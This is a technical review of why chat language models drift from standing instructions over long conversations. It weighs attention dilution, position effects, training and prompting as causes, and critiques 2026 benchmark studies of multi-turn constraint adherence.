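# Why language models break earlier instructions: architecture, training or prompting

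## How a chat model reads a conversation and comes to break an earlier instruction

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model, and a constraint is an instruction that still applies after the turn in which it was given. People often give these assistants constraints, such as replying only in French or staying under 200 words. Models often follow a constraint for a while and then stop.

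A user might open a chat by asking the assistant to answer without bullet points. The assistant agrees and writes its next several replies in plain paragraphs. At turn 15, the user asks for a long report comparing four suppliers. The assistant's report at turn 16 is full of bullet points, although the user never withdrew the earlier request.

In its *GPT-5 prompting guide*, OpenAI warns developers of almost the same case: adherence to Markdown instructions can degrade over a long conversation. Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting, and bullet points in chat replies usually come from it. (Adherence is the share of responses that follow a constraint, or the share of constraints that the model follows.) Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had already found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation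 in Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured drops in adherence of more than 11% as conversations grew, even when the model had only one constraint to follow.

Models differ widely, though. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on conversations with one standing rule. A reply counted as a success only if it followed the rule and did the task at hand. DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded every time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 62.4% of the time. Any explanation of the failures has to allow for such differences between models.

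### What the model receives

A chat model writes each reply using its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is all the text it receives for that reply. Nothing else carries over from one reply to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers reach Claude is stateless, so the developer ordinarily sends the full history with every request. A newer option lets Anthropic's server store the messages between requests, but the model still works from the whole conversation.

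According to the same guide, earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, and developers may write them themselves. So at turn 16 the model's only record of what it agreed to at turn 2 is the transcript, and the same text would have the same effect if a developer had invented it. "Memory" features also work by supplying text. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Claude writes notes in one conversation and the software inserts them at the start of the next.

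Product decisions partly determine where an instruction appears in this text. The system prompt, which the deployer writes to govern the whole conversation, traditionally comes first. But Anthropic now lets developers add system messages partway through a conversation on its recent models, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, one of the company's interfaces now places the developer's top-level instructions after the conversation.

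### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the context into tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes these as common word segments such as "ing" or "pre", though frequent words are often single tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

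The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and this addition is called the residual connection. The running total is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

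This design is the transformer, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the version with a causal mask as the standard one behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the running example, the vectors that the model computes for "no bullet points" therefore depend only on the text up to those words, and they are the same at turn 16 as at turn 2, provided that nobody has edited the beginning of the context. By turn 16, however, more text surrounds the instruction, and a different token is drawing on it.

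That drawing happens in attention heads, many of which run in parallel in each layer. For the current token, a head computes a query vector q. For every visible token j it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. All of these come from multiplying the tokens' vectors by matrices that training has set. The attention weight on token j is then

αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all visible tokens. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to exactly 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, and after one more multiplication it goes into the current token's residual stream.

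Suppose the context is just "No", "bullets" and "Report", and the head is computing its output at "Report". The numbers below are invented, and the example uses d = 4 and a single number in place of each value vector.

| Token | q·k | q·k / √4 | exp | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 |
| bullets | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 4 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

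The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0, or 7.63.

If we add a fourth token with a q·k of 2 and keep everything else the same, the weight on "No" drops from 0.665 to 0.534, although its own score hasn't changed. If the fourth token's q·k is −10 instead, the weight on "No" stays at 0.665 to three decimals. An added token always reduces the weight on the others, but the size of the reduction depends on the added token's score, which comes from trained matrices.

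In the standard design, words at turn 1 can affect a token at turn 16 only through attention heads, but the effect can be indirect. The assistant's earlier replies, all in plain paragraphs, are also in the context, and a head can pick up the absence of bullets from them. A low attention weight on the instruction is therefore weak evidence that the instruction has no effect.

In some current models, fewer layers can look back directly from a late reply to an early instruction. Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* notes that recent models remain similar to GPT-2 from 2019, but his *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* lists some departures. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to a window of 1,024 recent tokens, so in a long chat only the remaining layers can connect a late reply directly to a rule from turn 1. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replaces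 three of every four attention layers with a mechanism that needs less computation and keeps a compressed running summary of the text.

The softmax output doesn't depend on token order. If "No" and "bullets" swap places in the table, along with their numbers, the output is still 7.63. Phuong and Hutter point out that without some further signal, a transformer would treat a text as a bag of words. Positional encoding provides that signal. Older models add a vector for each position to the token's vector. Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them as well as their content.

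The model's weights come from two phases of training. Pretraining rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. If long reports in that text tend to contain lists, pretraining rewards the model for predicting lists in long reports. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. What post-training rewards depends on the conversations the developers choose. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) reviews earlier published methods for training models with programs that check instruction following, and observes that all of them use single-turn prompts. A model can get a perfect score on such prompts without having followed an instruction for more than one reply.

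### Four failures that look alike

The user who finds bullet points at turn 16 sees the same thing in each of the following cases.

The instruction may no longer be in the context. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first when the context window, the maximum the model can take in, fills up. Others replace earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction, which may lose details. Some windows hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a sixteen-turn chat will rarely fill one, but products can also leave text out on purpose. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves past turns by their similarity to the current question and keeps standing instructions in a separate block at the front. When they removed the block, the score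 for instruction adherence fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A rule about bullet points isn't similar in topic to a question about suppliers, so a search by topic would miss it.

An instruction can also be present in the transcript but have little influence on the reply. An experimenter can test this by deleting the instruction and running the same request again. If the instruction is about bullet points, for example, and they appear equally often with and without it, the instruction had no effect on their use.

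In other cases that test would show a clear effect, but the reply would still contain bullets because something else in the context or training had a stronger influence. The request for a long report may be enough. Zhu and Yuan deliberately built such pressure into their test. After a rule requiring exactly three bullet points, their simulated user asks for the pros and cons of several approaches, which invites a longer answer. Another instruction can also compete with the earlier one. A system prompt that Anthropic has published for Claude permits lists when the person asks for them, but also when an answer has many facets and needs lists to be clear, which could include a comparison of four suppliers. Earlier turns can add to the competing influence. *IHDec* (2026), a paper on conflicts between system prompts and users, reports the worst adherence in conversations where the user contradicted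 the system prompt twice, and largely attributes the failure to a history that reinforces the user's preferred formats.

A common test is the restatement probe, a side question that asks the model to repeat its constraints. Zhu and Yuan ask it in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't act as a reminder in the copy they score. A correct answer shows that the model can still read the rule, but because the question itself directs the model to the rule, the answer doesn't show whether the rule was weak or merely outweighed when the model wrote the report.

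Finally, the instruction may have been ambiguous, so it may be unclear whether the model broke it. "No bullet points, please", added to a first question, could cover that one answer or the whole chat, and the user may not have thought about whether it covers a document for other readers. Hong and colleagues contrast "Keep all future answers under 200 words" with "Summarize this article in 200 words", where only the first still applies after the current task. Zhu and Yuan likewise count a rule as persistent only if it stays active across turns, and only until the user updates or revokes it. These definitions make experiments cleaner, but the measured failure rates then leave out many of the cases that annoy real users.

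### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why models break constraints, and more than one could be true. Writers often call the attention and position explanations architectural limits, but not all writers mean the same thing by the phrase.

One possible explanation is attention dilution. Softmax attention weights add up to 1, so an instruction's total share of attention tends to fall as more tokens enter the context. Li and colleagues proposed that this decay contributes to the drift they measured, and *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering models, applies the same explanation to instructions that appear only once.

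The position explanation is that a text's influence depends on where it appears. *SeDT* (2026) argues that constraints from the middle turns of a conversation get too little attention because models favor the beginning and the end. In a related version, the cause is the distance between the instruction and the reply, as the positional encoding represents it.

Those who blame training say models have had too little practice at keeping and revising rules over many turns, because post-training has mostly rewarded good answers to single prompts. They expect that a model with the same architecture would keep to its constraints if developers trained it on suitable conversations. Varshney and Yadav set out to train a model this way.

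The prompting explanation is that a model breaks an earlier instruction because of the text people give it. The instruction may be vague or appear only once, or the conversation may be long and not show which parts still apply. Hong and colleagues start from a hypothesis of this kind. When a model stops following Markdown instructions, OpenAI recommends appending a new one every three to five user messages.

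## What would count as an architectural limit, and which experiments could show one

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of four models on conversations in which constraints accumulate over several turns. Under one of the methods tested, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72% at turn one to 6% at turn ten, while the larger gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% to 40%. The paper concludes that the problem "will likely require architectural support beyond pure scaling". This could mean that no transformer can do the task, that every transformer fails once the conversation is long enough, that transformers find the task harder than some other design would, or only that today's transformers do it badly. The scores are consistent with all four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

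### Four claims behind one phrase

A strict architectural limit is a failure that no choice of weights could fix in a model of a given design. Theorists have proved a few such limits, and the standard example involves PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer can do this for strings of every length. They count the positions in a string where flipping the bit would change the answer. For PARITY, this count is always n for a string of length n. For any function that a one-layer transformer computes, the average count grows at most like √n times a power of log n, which is far below n for long strings.

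The same paper constructs a four-layer transformer that does compute PARITY, with ordinary softmax attention and a causal mask. A claim of a strict limit therefore has to state precisely which design it covers, and "transformers" isn't precise enough. A single model of that design that passes the test refutes the claim, even if a thousand others fail.

A weaker claim is that any fixed set of weights fails eventually as the text grows. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, examined this with a task called FIRST, which asks whether a string begins with a 1. It is a toy version of an instruction at turn 1, because the answer depends on one early symbol and everything after it is filler (though nothing in the filler tempts the model to disobey). They chose the weights of a small transformer by hand, so that its final score is

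s = ± ½ × exp(c) / (exp(c) + n − 1)

where n is the length of the string and the sign is positive if the first symbol is 1. The fraction is the attention weight on the first symbol, and the constant c sets how strongly the model attends to it. A positive score gives "yes" a probability above one half, so the more probable answer is right at every length. But with c = 5, the probability of the right answer is 0.62 for ten symbols, 0.52 for a thousand and 0.5002 for a hundred thousand. Chiang and Cholak also describe a variant in which the filler contributes a little to the score. That one is reliable only if c is greater than log(n − 1), so with c = 5 it can make mistakes on strings longer than 149 symbols.

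Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply the attention scores by log n. With c = 1, the size of s then stays above ¼ however long the string is. Refuting a limit on length takes an argument like this one, which covers all lengths, rather than a test at one length. But a proof that the weights eventually fail is of little use to someone with a sixteen-turn chat unless it also gives the length at which they fail. The same is true of the argument that softmax attention must disperse, or spread out, as the context grows.

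Sometimes suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them. Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to compute PARITY, although they had written down weights that do. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* When a function depends on many input symbols at once, the weights that compute it sit at isolated points, and tiny changes to them produce a very different function on long inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) calls both PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable for long enough inputs", but Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn FIRST well in practice. These claims can both be right, because the proof concerns inputs beyond some length and training only uses strings of limited length.

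An architectural tilt is a tendency that a design has before training and that training can offset or strengthen. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, looked for one by measuring how strongly each input position affects the final token's vector in networks with random weights. The beginning and end had more influence than the middle. Chowdhury calls this an architectural prior, "not an insurmountable mathematical limit". A trained model of the same design that uses the middle well would refute a strict limit but not a tilt, because training may have offset the tilt. To refute a tilt, experiments would have to show that untrained networks lack the tendency and that the design is as easy to train away from it as toward it.

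The remaining possibility is that models learn the failure in training. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models keeping a running total made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. They suspect pretraining is the cause, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them, and they describe their results as facts about current models, not inherent properties of transformers. A researcher could refute this kind of explanation by training the same architecture without the suspected part of its training and finding that the failure remains. Finding the failure in every model on the market wouldn't count against a training cause, because developers train their models in similar ways.

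### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The table sets out six comparisons and what each explanation predicts for them if it is the whole story.

| Comparison | Attention dilution | Position | Training | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights and information, in one message or over several turns | No gap if both versions are equally long | No gap if the instruction is equally far from the reply | A gap even at equal length, smaller in models trained on many turns | A gap that clearer or repeated wording closes |
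| Same weights and text, with more attention on the instruction | Adherence recovers | Adherence recovers, mostly for badly placed instructions | Little change if the model reads the rule but has learned to favor something else | Little change if the instruction is vague |
| Same design, different training | Every version gets worse as the context grows | Every version neglects the same positions | Adherence depends on the conversations in the training data | Every version fails on unclear instructions |
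| Same training, different design | Designs that keep attention sharp in long contexts do better | The neglected positions change with the mask or the positional encoding | Similar failures in all designs | Similar failures in all designs |
| Same instruction, in another position or with padding | Padding hurts wherever it goes, and moving the instruction does little | Moving the instruction matters even at a fixed length | Effects match where instructions stood in the training data | Neutral padding does little, but text that makes the rule look outdated hurts |
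| Restatement probe alongside behavior | Recall falls with adherence, unless the question restores attention | Recall is worst for badly placed instructions, with the same exception | Good recall, poor adherence | Good recall, or a different reading of the rule |

Testing the effect of delivery alone requires keeping the content the same. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) call a single prompt information-equivalent to a series of messages if it contains exactly what the messages contain together. They give a model the original problem, the same problem as a bullet list in one message, and the items of that list one per turn. If the model does worse on the bullet list than on the original, splitting the problem has damaged the text, so they don't use that split.

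Chen and colleagues infer that the problem is "behavioral rather than capability-bound" because models do better when a task arrives in one message than when it is spread over many. They are right that the models can do the task itself, since the same weights solve it in one message. But only a model that solves the task when the pieces arrive over many turns could show that the architecture allows it. Their tasks also differ from standing rules, because the user supplies missing details and the model only has to answer once.

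Changing a model's attention can have side effects. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models to recall lists, then disrupted whole attention layers that put most of their weight on the first token. Recall fell across the entire list. Disrupting attention at other positions caused only local damage, which ruled out the possibility that any disruption would have the same effect. An experiment that raises attention on an instruction needs a similar control, such as raising attention by the same amount on an unrelated sentence.

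Salvatore and colleagues also changed only the training. They trained GPT-2 and Llama designs from random weights on tasks that ask for different parts of a list. Changing only the design is harder. For one of the tasks, they compared a recurrent network, which reads text in order, with T5, a transformer whose encoder looks in both directions. The two differ in much besides reading direction, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature caused any difference in their recall.

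An experimenter can separate the effects of dilution and distance by varying where padding goes. Padding before the instruction adds competing tokens without moving the instruction further from the reply. Padding after the instruction adds competing tokens and also increases that distance. If only padding after the instruction reduces compliance, distance is the better explanation, although the experimenter should also check whether the instruction's absolute position matters.

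The restatement probe is the weakest of the six on its own. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found models that recite a rule correctly while breaking it, and every explanation in the table is consistent with this result.

Outside researchers can't make all of these comparisons on the best-known models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't disclose the full designs. They can change the text but not the attention, the training or the architecture. The gap between DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro in Zhu and Yuan's test, for example, could have come from either the design or the training. Open models also often differ in both. Sinha and colleagues saw Qwen3-Next, which mixes standard attention with another mechanism, outperform larger models that use standard attention alone. They took this as a hint that architecture matters,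 but those models also had different training.

### What a successful repair shows

A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure, because it can compensate for the cause without removing it. Researchers often assume that it does. If a method that raises attention on the instruction improves adherence, for example, they conclude that low attention was the cause. On the FIRST task, transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on short strings did badly on strings of length 1,000. Training on longer strings helped, and so did multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string length. The first repair changes the data and the second changes the architecture, so the success of either one doesn't show whether training or architecture caused the failure.

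The same difficulty comes up with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found that these models did not make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to reach the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the context, or that the software may have weakened the influence of past turns by removing earlier reasoning from the context. Removing earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, which makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't exclude the first.

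In a stronger test, the researcher also adds the suspected cause to a conversation that was going well. The failure should then appear, and a change of similar size that leaves the suspected cause alone should not produce it.

Repeating an instruction is the most common repair and one of the hardest to interpret. Suppose a developer follows OpenAI's advice and appends a fresh Markdown instruction every few messages, and the model's formatting improves. The new copy is closer to the reply and in a different position. It also adds to the number of tokens that carry the rule, and it shows that the user still wants the rule followed. An experiment could separate these effects by running several versions of the same conversation:

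- one copy, moved from the beginning to the end
- two copies, both at the beginning
- the original copy, plus a closing line such as "my earlier formatting request still applies"

If the closing line works as well as a second full copy of the rule, the rule's wording didn't need to be recent. But the line might work by directing attention back to the original, so the result wouldn't rule out dilution. The effect can also depend on the model, as Kruthof's reminders reduced violations in some models and hardly changed them in others.

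### Things that grow together in a conversation

At turn 16, a conversation has more messages, tokens and topics than at turn 2, and more of the model's own writing, including its mistakes. In many tests it also has more constraints. A graph of adherence against turns shows the combined effect of these differences.

Adding constraints can by itself cause a steep fall in accuracy. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, the constraints accumulate over the conversation. If each turn added one constraint and the model satisfied each independently at its turn-one rate, then with ten constraints Qwen3-8B would fall from 72% to 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, and gpt-oss-120b from 93% to about 48%. The measured figures were 6% and 40%. This calculation is rough, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without the model getting any worse at following a single constraint.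 The paper mentions that the growing set of constraints would produce this kind of curve, which makes its appeal to architecture harder to justify. An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the number of constraints or scoring each one separately.

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to separate the effect of conversation length from that of past mistakes. The model has a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and at each turn it adds the number for a new word to a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. If the history has no errors, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer conversation. Adding errors to the history and measuring accuracy at the same turn then shows how much further loss they cause. Both length and errors generally reduced accuracy, but very large models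 that answered without thinking first were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history and still got worse when it contained errors. The same could happen with bullet points, since a slip at turn 9 leaves an example in the context that later replies may copy.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed the model's own writing more thoroughly by replacing each earlier reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]". This kept the number of turns and everything the user wrote. In one example, a user asks for code using one method of analysis and later switches to another, and the model carries over a setting that belongs only to the old method. Without its previous reply in the context, it gets the code right. The researchers scored replies on quality and on staying on topic, not on following standing rules. A test of rule-following would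 also need a version that replaces each reply with unrelated text of the same length, because the placeholder makes the context much shorter.

Topic changes can make it unclear whether an earlier rule still applies. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations are self-contained, and users may not expect an earlier request to cover them. A test that mixes topics should therefore state the rule's scope.

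Even filler messages affect the model. Kruthof had the simulated user say only "Continue." to add turns without adding pressure, but acknowledges that the word invites the model to elaborate.

### Two models of the same design

Suppose a laboratory trains two models with identical architectures, one on only short chats and the other on long chats with rules that stay in force throughout. Both models get the same amount of text and the same number of rules, so that the second doesn't get more practice with instructions. The laboratory then tests both on forty-turn chats with rules that were in neither model's training data.

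If the long-chat model passes and the short-chat model fails, the design has no strict limit at forty turns, and the training data made the difference. The design might still make the task harder to learn. The laboratory could test this by training a second design on the same long chats and comparing how many examples each design needs before it passes. The result also wouldn't show whether the model would pass at four thousand turns.

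Chiang and Cholak ran a miniature version of this experiment. They trained the same small transformer on FIRST with strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300, and tested it on strings of length 1,000. The model trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the model gave to the first symbol in the test. This is probably because, in the formula for the variant, c has to exceed 2.2 for strings of length 10 and 6.9 for strings of length 1,000, and training only on short strings doesn't require the larger value. Here short training strings caused the attention dilution that made the model fail, so evidence for dilution is not necessarily evidence against the training explanation.

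If both models fail, the cause could be any of the three that Kozachinskiy and colleagues list for failed training: the model may fit its training examples too closely, training may be unable to find weights that work, or no such weights may exist. Only the last is a strict limit. For example, Chiang and Cholak tried many training settings without success on PARITY, a task they had already shown a transformer can do. To blame the architecture, the laboratory would need a proof, or at least many more attempts with different amounts of data and different model sizes.

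If both pass, the design can do the task without long-chat training. The failures in commercial models would then have to come from something the experiment left out, such as vaguer instructions or training that rewards conflicting behavior. The test might also have been too easy.

A strict limit would also be refuted if the short-chat model passed and the long-chat model failed, strange as that result would be, because one model of the design passed. The long chats might have taught the wrong lesson. For example, if users in them often abandoned a rule without saying so, the model could have learned that old rules lapse. The laboratory should first check whether the long-chat model also fails on short chats, which would suggest that the training run had gone badly.

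Real results would probably be less clear-cut, with both models getting worse as the chats grow and the long-chat model getting worse more slowly. The laboratory could then keep adding long chats to the training data. If the decline kept shrinking, the model had been trained on too few long chats. If the decline leveled off well above zero, a tilt or a limit on length would become more likely, although the model might just have stopped learning from the added data.

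## How adherence changes with more turns and with more constraints

Accuracy can fall during a conversation because each constraint becomes harder to follow as the turns accumulate, or because the user keeps adding constraints. Experiments from 2026 consistently found that the number of constraints has a large effect, but their results on conversation length differ. One found that accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations, while another found no change between four and ten turns.

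### Many constraints in one prompt

If breaking one constraint doesn't change a model's chance of breaking another, the success rates multiply, as in the earlier calculation for Qwen3-8B. A model that follows each constraint 90% of the time would then follow all of them 73% of the time with three constraints, 43% with eight and 28% with twelve.

The effect of number is easiest to see without any conversation. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models single prompts with between 1 and 12 constraints, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. A program checked every answer. With k constraints in the prompt, the average share that the models followed was close to

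72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each added constraint cut the success rate on individual constraints by about 8%. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. Constraints therefore do crowd each other a little, on top of the multiplication. With eight in the prompt, the models followed about 41% of them but followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% for full compliance at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

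The curve fitted to full compliance is almost exactly exponential, losing about 31% of its value with each added constraint. It has no threshold at which models start to fail, although Vasileva's term for this collapse, "phase transition", suggests one.

Vasileva's claim that failures are nearly independent also needs some care. It is based on the correlations between pairs of constraints, which average 0.067, where 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The pairs with high correlations mostly depend on the same feature of the answer, such as the number of sentences. Yet if failures were independent, the share of fully compliant answers would be 0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%, far below the measured 5.7%. Much of this gap probably comes from averaging over very different models, since a few strong ones produce most of the fully compliant answers. Failures also cluster. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4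 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. When Vasileva let models try the same prompt five times, the improvement was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would give, because models tended to fail the same prompts again.

Some of the measured decline comes from output limits rather than constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, which gave it room to finish reasoning and write the answer.

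### Fifty turns under the same constraint

To study the effect of conversation length, Canaverde and colleagues took constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They kept 1,446 that suit most tasks, that models rarely satisfy by accident, and that three judge models usually score the same way. They then wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 imaginary users and combined each user's questions with constraints in seven ways, giving 1,400 conversations. Each of the eleven models tested generated its own replies throughout.

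A reply counted as correct only if it met every constraint in force at that turn. In testing, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the right verdict on about 94% of replies but wrongly failed almost 12% of the compliant ones. These errors lower the scores but shouldn't produce a trend, because the judge is given only the reply and the constraint, not the conversation.

| Constraints | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
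|---|---|---|
| One, from turn 1 | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then one more every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Up to three, added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives much smaller falls of more than 11% with one constraint, over 40% with several, and more than 9% when constraints change at random. These appear to be the best model's results, although the abstract doesn't say so. The introduction adds a fall of 38% for three simultaneous constraints, but this matches the average over all models. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a later study of how many instructions models can handle, repeats 11%, 38% and 40% side by side as if they were comparable. Averaged over all models, going from one constraint to three at the start raises the fall from 26% to 38%, rather than from 11%.

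It is also unclear whether a fall of 26% means 26 percentage points or 26% of the starting accuracy. A model that began at 80% would end at 54% on the first reading and 59% on the second. The chart of these results shows the "change in per-turn accuracy", which suggests percentage points.

The largest fall, 63%, is from one constraint at turn 1 to three at turn 50, so it combines the effects of more turns and more constraints. Only the first two rows of the table keep the number of constraints fixed, so they are better evidence for the effect of more turns.

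The third row can still be compared with the second at the same turn. Once the third constraint is added, models do worse than in conversations that had all three from the start. Both kinds of conversation then have the same number of constraints, but two of the three are more recent in the third row, so models should do better there if distance from the instruction explained the difference. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or working out how to combine them with new ones. Models may also treat a new constraint as a replacement for the old one, or copy their earlier replies from when fewer constraints applied.

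In another set of conversations, the user replaced the single constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long history didn't prevent models from following a constraint in the latest message. But after a replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after turn 1. One possible reason is that the model's replies under the old constraint remain in the context as examples of how to answer.

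Zhu and Yuan found much less decline. Over their seven models, which also had one constraint each, average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. They then tested six of the models, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, in longer conversations and measured 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each of these figures rests on only 72 replies, so the difference between turns 12 and 50 comes to three replies. (The paper's averages for each type of constraint also differ between its text and its table.)

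The choice of models may explain part of this difference. Ten of the eleven models that Canaverde and colleagues tested have open weights, and some are small enough to run on a laptop. Zhu and Yuan mostly tested large commercial models. *IHBench* (2026) found a similar split among voice assistants, though it measured whether they completed tasks, not whether they followed constraints. With each further user message, the odds of success fell by about 5% for open-weight models and 1.6% for closed ones. Training, size or the way the models process speech could explain the gap, but the test couldn't separate these causes.

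### Up to ten turns, with number and length varied separately

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 1,245 conversations for *COMPLEXIF*, setting the numbers of constraints and turns independently. Each conversation has four to ten user messages and one to three format constraints. The first constraint is in the opening message and any others come later. A program scores only the reply to the last message.

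The constraints are hard. One, for example, requires each sentence to start with the last word of the sentence before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, satisfying every constraint in 48.4% of conversations, compared with an average of 25.1%.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
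| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |

With three constraints, most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was high or low. The two Gemini models kept about half. The average share of individual constraints that models satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%, so the pass rate fell because models had to satisfy several constraints at once, not because they got worse at each one.

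Failures clustered here too. In conversations with three constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 42.3% of the constraints. If its failures were independent, it would have satisfied all three 7.6% of the time, but it did so 15.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that some conversations make every constraint in them hard to satisfy. The gap is wider in a second part of their benchmark, where judge models score requirements such as keeping a certain tone or persona. In the 24 longest tasks, with about 16 requirements each, models met 84% of the requirements on average. If failures were independent, they would have met every requirement in a task about 6% of the time, but the average was 28.3%. So when failures cluster, multiplying the rates, as in the example with 0.9, exaggerates how much adding constraints lowers the chance of satisfying them all.

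Xu and colleagues estimated that the pass rate rose by 0.53 points with each additional turn, with a standard error of 0.46, which is consistent with no change. It could also reflect a decline of at most about 0.4 points per turn, or a little over 2 points between four turns and ten. Models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison has a weakness, because the first constraint always comes in the opening message and so its age can't vary separately from the length of the conversation.

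### Why the two results may differ

The results might be compatible. If the average fall of 26% is in percentage points and spread evenly over 49 turns, models lose about half a point per turn, or 3 points over six turns, which is slightly more than Xu and colleagues' data allow. But the 12% fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would be only 1.5 points over six turns, which is consistent with their data. If the percentages are instead relative to starting accuracy, even the average fall would be less than 1 point on their benchmark, too small to detect. Xu and colleagues also suggest that much longer conversations may behave differently from theirs.

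Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced the constraint every five or ten turns, accuracy fell between replacements, even though Xu and colleagues found no drop in adherence for constraints that old.

The two experiments also differ in whose earlier replies the model sees. In Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, a model's own mistakes stay in the context and may lead to more, as in Sinha and colleagues' counting experiment. Xu and colleagues give every model the same earlier replies, written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so a weak model's own mistakes can't lead to more. Good earlier replies may even serve as examples for it to follow.

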